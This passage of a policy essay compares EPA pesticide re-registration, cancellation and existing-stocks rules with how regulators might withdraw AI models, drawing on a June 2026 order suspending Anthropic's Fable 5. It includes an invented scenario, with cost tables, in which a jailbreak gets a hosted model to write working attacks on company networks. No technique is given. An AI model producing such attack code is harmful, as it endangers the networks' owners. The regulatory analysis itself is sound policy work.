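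Final decisions are slow partly because EPA must first assess each chemical's effect on endangered species. The whole review, including that assessment, typically takes at least four years and sometimes more than twelve. Interim decisions come sooner and can tighten labels or end uses. By September 2022, 140 of the 582 interim and final decisions had led to the cancellation of some or all uses. For conventional pesticides, nearly 70 percent of decisions required new measures to reduce risk.

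The House's version of the 2026 farm bill would have moved the deadline again, to 2031. Before passing the bill, the House voted 280 to 142 to remove its most controversial pesticide provisions, according to farmdoc daily (2026). In July, the industry group CropLife America was still asking for more time in its *2026 Policy Priorities* (2026). Thirty groups opposed a blanket extension in *Oppose Farm Bill Section 10204's 5-year Extension of Pesticide Registration Review Deadlines* (2026). They proposed yearly extensions, each conditional on EPA finishing reviews of at least 100 ingredients and on Congress paying for more staff. If either condition was not met, the old deadline would return. That would put pressure on EPA and Congress, but a pesticide maker would still lose nothing if they failed.

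### What this would mean for AI models

Most models would be out of use before a two-year hearing ended. A 1,000-day hearing that opened on the day of the June order would end in March 2029. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after 84 days, and at that pace it would release about a dozen newer versions by then.

Rapid replacement gives an AI developer less reason to defend an old model for years, but it also lets the developer end the case easily by contesting the order for a few months, retiring the model when the next one is ready, and arguing that there is nothing left to decide. EPA's renewal of dicamba ended the first lawsuit in much the same way. The successor may have the same fault, because developers often build a new version from the previous one and train it on similar data.

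A statute could deal with this by carrying the agency's finding over to later versions of the model. If a hearing established that a particular technique got working attack code out of one version, the developer would have to test the next version against that technique before releasing it. The developer could still show that the new version resists the technique, but could not reargue whether it had worked on the earlier one.

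A law could go further by letting the largest developers offer a model for only twelve months at a time. To renew, a developer would file its latest test results, the serious incidents it knew of, and evidence that it had fixed the faults others had reported. If it filed nothing, permission would end without a hearing on whether the model was dangerous. EPA took years to show that individual pesticides were harmful, but it removed more than 200 cases whose makers did not meet their re-registration obligations.

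The law would also need a rule for late renewal decisions. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a licence for a continuing activity stays in force while the agency considers a renewal that the holder applied for on time. If the agency were understaffed, a twelve-month approval could become permanent. But ending permission automatically would be unfair to a developer that had filed everything. A workable compromise would let a model stay available for a short fixed period if its file were complete, and end permission at once if the developer had left out something the agency had asked for in advance.

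Congress could borrow this idea without creating a full licence. Developers would have to file a safety record for each model and update it, and would have to stop offering a model if its record was missing or out of date. Officials would not have to certify that any model was safe. This would preserve much of what worked in the 1988 law and need far fewer staff. A developer could still file a thorough record of a dangerous model, so the agency would need an emergency power to withdraw it.

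Expiry would have little effect on an open-weight model after its release, since the developer might earn nothing from it and have no reason to renew.

### Objections to approvals that expire

Because renewal costs money, a developer might retire an older model that earned little, even if a hospital had spent a year fitting its software to it. Pesticide makers dropped uses on minor crops for the same reason. Renewal would cost less if it covered only what had changed since the last one. An agency could also let the hospital, or another company, pay for the tests when the developer would not.

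Repeated filing also favours large companies, which can spread the cost of a compliance department over more customers. Pesticide law reduces this advantage. EPA lowers some fees for small businesses, and a newcomer can rely on an established company's studies if it pays for them. An AI law could let a firm that adapts an approved model cite the original tests and add only the tests its changes require. Exempting companies below a revenue threshold would also help, but the exemption would cover a small company with a very capable model.

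EPA's record gives the most support to the objection that reviews become routine. EPA's *FY 2025 Pesticide Registration Improvement Act (PRIA) Annual Report* (2026) lists 1,731 completed applications for new or changed registrations and no denials. The lack of denials overstates EPA's leniency, because companies withdrew 106 applications and EPA closed another 18 without granting them. EPA also completed 65 percent of the applications late. Congress gave the pesticide programme about $138 million that year, $28 million below the minimum the law normally requires for EPA to charge application fees.

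An AI agency with the same shortage of money and staff would probably approve renewals after a quick look at the paperwork. It could reduce that risk by examining a random sample of files in depth each year, publishing the results, and running its own tests on the sampled models. Fees could pay for those tests, but the law should set the fees in advance so that the agency's income does not depend on approving the models it examines.

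## What happens to those who depend on the model

When a pesticide's registration ends, warehouses and farms still hold product that people have paid for. EPA decides in the cancellation order who may sell or use these existing stocks and until when. FIFRA allows continued sale or use only if it would not cause unreasonable harm, so the terms get stricter as the danger rises.

### Selling off, using up and phasing out

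The terms for withdrawing a pesticide can be generous. PolicyRisk's *More Pesticides Hit the EPA Exit* summarises an order of 10 February 2026 that gives most of the affected makers a year to sell their remaining stock. Shops and farmers may sell and use their own stock until it runs out, as long as they follow the old label. The 2024 emergency order against the weedkiller DCPA was stricter and stopped farmers from using even the containers they already owned.

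Diazinon was once a common insecticide in American homes. EPA barred shops from selling diazinon products for nearly all indoor uses after 31 December 2002, but planned to let people use up what they already had.

EPA also staggers end dates by crop. It ended the use of azinphos-methyl, an insecticide dangerous to farmworkers, on Brussels sprouts in 2007, on almonds and walnuts in 2009, and on apples, pears and cherries in 2012. Fruit growers got the latest date because EPA judged that they needed more time to switch.

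The terms for existing stocks of a banned pesticide can matter to neighbours and farmworkers as much as the ban itself. EPA has followed a general policy on these stocks since 1991, and it agreed in a settlement to give the public a larger role in applying that policy (EPA 1996).

### Paying for stock that nobody may use

FIFRA, the federal pesticide law, compensates some owners of withdrawn products. Under the U.S. Code section *Indemnities*, owners qualify only if EPA suspended the product and then cancelled it, they owned some just before EPA announced the suspension, and they lost money as a result. A cancellation without a suspension doesn't qualify, presumably because owners then have time to sell.

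Under *7 USC 136m*, the payment is based on what the owner paid, excluding transport, and cannot exceed the market value just before the announcement. Suppose a farmer bought 200 gallons at $30 each and the price had fallen to $25 by then. If EPA lets her use 50 gallons, she can claim $25 for each of the other 150, or $3,750. She gets nothing for a crop that fails because she could not spray it. The growers in the dinoseb case would likewise have received payment only for their unused dinoseb.

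Until 1988, manufacturers could also claim compensation for unsold stock, and EPA had to accept suspended and cancelled products for disposal. The agency had recently suspended the fumigant EDB as well as dinoseb, so the costs of compensation and disposal threatened its budget. One dinoseb claim reached the Claims Court, where the parties disputed an agreement that EPA would process the claim quickly, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Cedar Chem. Corp. v. United States* (1989).

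Congress then limited the government's liability. It kept payments to farmers and other final users, which come from a Treasury fund rather than EPA's budget, but required a specific appropriation in advance for any payment to manufacturers. Manufacturers also took over most of the storage and disposal. Ferguson and Gray (1989) write in *1988 FIFRA Amendments* that the changes protect EPA's budget from "debilitating diversions". Ferguson was a lawyer for the manufacturers' association and Gray for EPA, so the two sides evidently agreed on the problem. An agency will hesitate to impose a ban if it has to pay for it out of its own budget.

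### Users who wanted the hearing to go on

Some users would rather keep a product than be compensated for losing it. In 1979 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court for southern states, ruled on whether users of Mirex, an insecticide for fire ants, could continue a cancellation hearing after its maker had given up.

EPA's hearing on Mirex opened in July 1973, ran for three years and produced more than 13,000 pages, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *McGill v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1979). In May 1976 Allied Chemical transferred its Mirex registrations to a Mississippi public authority that fought fire ants. Four months later the authority offered to give up the registrations and phase out production if the hearing stopped. EPA accepted, although users and the Department of Agriculture objected. Users, including Hawaii's pineapple growers, asked a court to make EPA finish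 the hearing.

The statute did not cover this situation. Congress had given users the right to request a hearing after Edwin Crosby of the National Canners Association warned that manufacturers might not defend minor uses. But Crosby had assumed that the manufacturer would keep selling the product for other uses. Judge Alvin Rubin acknowledged that both sides had plausible arguments and ruled for EPA. He reasoned that otherwise a single user could force a long and expensive hearing even if the maker and the agency had settled the day after the notice.

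Rubin's concern about cost is convincing when a hearing has barely begun, but weaker when it has run for three years and, as he conceded, might need little more time. A statute could stop users from starting a hearing on their own but let them ask for a decision once most of the evidence is in.

He also pointed out that users could apply to hold the registration themselves, even if they could not manufacture the product, and could use the evidence from the abandoned hearing. A growers' association with a registration can pay a factory to make the chemical. Customers of a hosted AI model have no similar option, because nobody can run the model without its weights, which the developer keeps.

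### What customers lost in June 2026

On the evening of the June order, the programmer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. Willison (2026) recorded the first failure at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time, more than four and a half hours after Commerce's letter arrived. Anthropic's public statement was out by 9:01 p.m., so customers who saw it had about an hour's warning, while others found out when their software stopped working.

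Companies that resold access had to pass the order on. Amazon's cloud service revoked access in every region at Anthropic's request, according to a notice copied by IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), which classed the outage as "minor". GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from its coding assistant, Copilot, the same day. Vercel, whose gateway routes requests to many companies' models, said in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know "if or when" access would return.

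The description "minor" was probably right for most customers, since few could have depended on a model so new. The UK's AI Security Institute was affected more, because it was evaluating the two models when it lost access and no other model could replace them. It was also part of a close ally's government, and its work might have helped Commerce judge the danger.

### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that sells document-drafting software to lawyers, sued the federal government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Anthropic was not a party to the suit.

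To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, meaning an injury that the defendant caused and a ruling could relieve. Legion relied on a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The order also directly covered some of its programmers, who were Canadians working in Canada. This gave Legion a stronger case than an all-American company, which lost access only because Anthropic could not tell its customers apart. A judge could not have ordered Anthropic to restore the model, but Anthropic plainly wanted to, so Legion probably had standing.

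The rest of Legion's case was harder to make. It alleged that Commerce had exceeded the export control act, the Administrative Procedure Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. But Congress has exempted most export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick had not cited the emergency powers act.

The claim of existential harm was also doubtful. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable* quotes Legion as saying it had lost "the latest tool at the center of its development", but Legion had had access to that tool for only three days and could still use Opus 4.8. Its rivals lost Fable 5 at the same time, so Legion fell behind only the rivals that relied on another developer's best model.

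Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case. Legion's lawyer Diana Shutzer said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that any company building on American AI still faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". Spencer Fane represented Legion, so the firm's criticism of Commerce's letters comes from an interested party.

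Courts sometimes continue with a case after the government reverses the challenged action, if the government could easily repeat it. Commerce had reserved the right to reimpose the controls, but Legion did not pursue this argument, so no court has decided whether a customer can challenge the withdrawal of a model.

### How much notice people get

Developers and platforms regularly remove models that people still use, usually with more warning than Anthropic's customers had in June. The Pentagon also allowed more time, even though it had declared Anthropic a security risk. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggest that the Pentagon's contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

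| Model and place | Who removed it | Notice | Suggested substitute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5, everywhere (June 2026) | Anthropic, under Commerce's order | About an hour | Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 4.6 (fast), in Copilot (June 2026) | GitHub | 11 days | Opus 4.8 (fast) |
| GPT-4o, in ChatGPT (February 2026) | OpenAI | About two weeks | Newer OpenAI models |
| Claude Sonnet 4, in Copilot (May 2026) | GitHub | 31 days, then 5 more | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
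| Six models, in Copilot (September 2026) | GitHub | 32 days | A newer model for each |
| Claude, in military systems (2026) | The Pentagon | Up to 180 days | None named |

A developer's promise of notice may not cover people who use its model through another company. In 2025 Anthropic's documentation promised at least 60 days' notice before it retired a public model. Copilot users depend on GitHub's decisions, and GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of Opus 4.6 (fast)* (2026) gave them 11 days. Some company administrators also had to enable the replacement model before their staff could use it. GitHub (2026) extended the deadline for Claude Sonnet 4 on the day it was due to expire, which was little help to customers who had already rushed to meet it.

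In its September removals, GitHub let individual subscribers who had paid for a year keep using Claude Sonnet 4.6 after everyone else lost it (GitHub, 2026). This exception resembles an existing stocks order.

Some users do not regard a newer model as a substitute for the one it replaces. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Many users protested, some because they had come to treat GPT-4o as a companion, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 (Kim, 2026, *GitHub Copilot Drops Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5*). OpenAI justified the retirement by pointing out that only about 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but that was probably hundreds of thousands of people. Their loss was real, though they could not have given it a monetary value in a claim for compensation.

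### What breaks when the model changes

The simplest applications send a model a written prompt and show the reply to a person. Even these need work after a switch to another model, because developers refine prompts by trial and error on a particular model. The new model may write longer answers, refuse more requests or put dates in a format that other software cannot read.

Some customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. The resulting changes to the model's weights are useless without the original weights. If the model is withdrawn, the customer has to repeat the training on a new model, which is possible only if the new model's developer allows it and the customer has kept the examples. Many document search tools use a model to turn each document into a list of numbers. Another model's numbers are not comparable, so the tool has to process the whole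 archive again.

In medicine and law, the main burden of replacing a model is often checking the new one. Suppose a hospital uses a model to flag dangerous combinations of drugs. To be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 percent of them, the hospital has to test it on about 300 known dangerous combinations without a single miss. Those results apply only to the model it tested. If a pharmacist needs ten minutes to review each case, checking a new model takes 50 hours before anybody can rely on it, and one miss means testing more cases.

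Agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, are the most sensitive to small differences between models. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 20-step task without a mistake about 82 percent of the time, if the mistakes are independent. At 98 percent per step, it does so only 67 percent of the time. A withdrawal can also interrupt an agent halfway through a task, when it has changed only some of a company's records. The error message that Willison received listed Opus 4.8 as the replacement, but a program that receives such a message stops unless its author wrote code to handle it.

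The substitute for a withdrawn model also has to be legally acceptable. Anthropic stores Fable 5 prompts for 30 days and offers no exemption, according to Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*. A law firm that has promised its clients not to let anyone else store their documents could not switch to Fable 5.

### Stocks that never run out

Open-weight models are the hardest case of existing stocks because the copies never run out. An order withdrawing one therefore needs a final date for use and a way to enforce it.

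Officials can have a model's files removed from the large websites that host them. This stops casual downloads, but copies remain on private machines and file-sharing networks. Altered versions are harder to find because changing a single weight changes the file's digital fingerprint. The websites therefore have to rely partly on what uploaders disclose about a version's origin.

Cloud companies that run open-weight models for paying customers are easier to control because there are fairly few of them and they know their customers. Many people use large open-weight models through these companies because they do not own the expensive hardware the models need. An order could also forbid businesses to use the model in products or at work. Most established firms would comply, since they face auditors, insurers and lawsuits.

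These measures work best against harm that nobody intends. If an open-weight model gives dangerous advice about drug doses, an order can get most clinics to stop using it, because they want to avoid the harm too. But an order against a model that helps people break into computer networks mainly removes it from people who were not going to misuse it. In that case, officials would do better to warn likely targets and help them repair their systems.

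The developer can publish a repaired version, and an order can require commercial users to install it by a certain date. This is the closest equivalent to exchanging a faulty product, though holders who prefer the old version will keep it.

If a hospital runs its own copy of a model, nobody outside can switch it off. Anthropic's customers lacked that protection in June. Dependent users may therefore move to open-weight models after sudden orders against hosted ones, which would leave regulators with less control in the next emergency.

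### An invented withdrawal in three stages

Suppose an agency finds on 1 March that a jailbreak gets a hosted model to write working attacks on company networks, and that the developer cannot repair the safeguard for months. Three groups use the model. Members of the public use it through a consumer chat service, where anyone can open an account and ask anything. A hospital uses it to check prescriptions, and only its pharmacists can enter requests, through a fixed form. A software firm has built a coding assistant on it for 200 business customers, whom the firm knows by name.

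The risk from leaving the model running and the burden of switching both differ by group. The burden figures below are invented and could be in any unit.

| | Chat service | Software firm | Hospital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected harm for each week of continued use | 5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Cost of switching at once | 2 | 40 | 100 |
| Cost of switching after preparation | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Preparation needed | 1 week | 6 weeks | 16 weeks |
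| Total cost if it prepares first | 1 + 5 = 6 | 10 + 12 = 22 | 20 + 8 = 28 |
| Cheaper choice | Switch at once | Prepare first | Prepare first |

If the agency ended all use on 1 March, the total cost would be 2 + 40 + 100 = 142. With separate dates it is 2 + 22 + 28 = 52. The agency could set these terms:

| | Chat service | Software firm | Hospital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last day of use | 2 March | 12 April | 21 June |
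| Substitute | The developer's previous model | The previous model, or a rival's | Any model that passes the hospital's 300-case test |
| Who can get a waiver | Blind users who rely on its descriptions of images | Customers whose switch is half finished | The hospital, if every substitute fails the test |
| Waiver terms | 30 days, for image descriptions only | 30 days, with security requests blocked | 60 days, with weekly reports on use |

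The agency should require the software firm and the hospital to log their requests from the first day and report suspicious ones. If somebody misuses the model through the coding assistant, the agency can move the firm's withdrawal date earlier. The agency should also answer waiver requests within a few days. If it misses that deadline, the hospital's request could count as granted, because continued use there does little harm, and all other requests could count as refused.

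For all this, the developer would have to keep a list of its main business customers and what they use the model for. A staged withdrawal will also lead every firm to describe its own work as essential. EPA gets similar claims when growers ask for more time, and it asks them for evidence about substitutes and losses. Requiring the same evidence from the model's customers would discourage the weakest requests.

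### Models too widely used to withdraw

A ban becomes more expensive with every customer who builds on a model. A developer could therefore make its model nearly safe from withdrawal by spreading it quickly, even at a loss, before anybody has tested it thoroughly. Politicians would also hear from thousands of affected businesses at once, while the people a withdrawal protected might never know that it had helped them.

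Developers retire widely used models every few months, and their customers cope with a few weeks' notice and a newer model. This is the best evidence against the objection that withdrawal would be too disruptive. An order to withdraw a model on the same terms should disrupt people about as much as an ordinary retirement. Serious damage comes from a sudden order or the lack of a substitute, and an agency can often avoid both.

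Users of a withdrawn model cannot always switch to another. For each Claude and Gemini model it removed in September, GitHub suggested a replacement from the same developer. If an order covered a whole family of models, or a fault turned up in every leading model, the usual substitute would be unavailable too. Dependence might then make a full withdrawal impractical, and the agency would have to block particular functions and limit who could use the rest.

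Three remedies would reduce the problem if developers and customers arranged them in advance.

A fallback duty would require the developer to keep an earlier model available for, say, a year, so that customers can switch to it. Keeping old models running ties up computing power, and an older model may have weaker safeguards. *The Off Switch*, by the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka, puts part of the duty on customers, advising them to list the workflows that depend on one model and confirm that a comparable alternative exists. Vercel lets its customers name a backup model that takes over automatically. A hospital should be able to refuse this automatic switch, because a drug checker that stops is safer than one that silently continues on a model the hospital hasn't tested.

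Under escrow, an independent body holds a copy of the weights and the software needed to run them, and releases them on agreed conditions. This would address the problem users faced in the Mirex case. If a developer went bankrupt or abandoned a model for commercial reasons, its customers could pay a cloud company to keep the model running. Escrow does not help when the agency has withdrawn the model as dangerous, since the withdrawal order would have to cover the escrow copy too. The copy also adds a risk of theft, so escrow suits older and less capable models better than the newest ones.

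Compensation is the hardest part to design. The pesticide formula covers unused product. For a hosted model, the equivalent would be refunding prepaid credits, which the developer can do itself. Most of a customer's loss is the labour of adapting to a new model. If the government paid for all of it, an agency would be reluctant to withdraw a model even on good evidence, and customers would have less reason to prepare a backup.

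A narrower rule would pay customers' documented switching costs, up to a limit, only when a court finds an order unlawful. The money should come from the Treasury, not the agency's budget, as it does for farmers under FIFRA. A developer should have no claim if it knew of the fault and kept selling the model.
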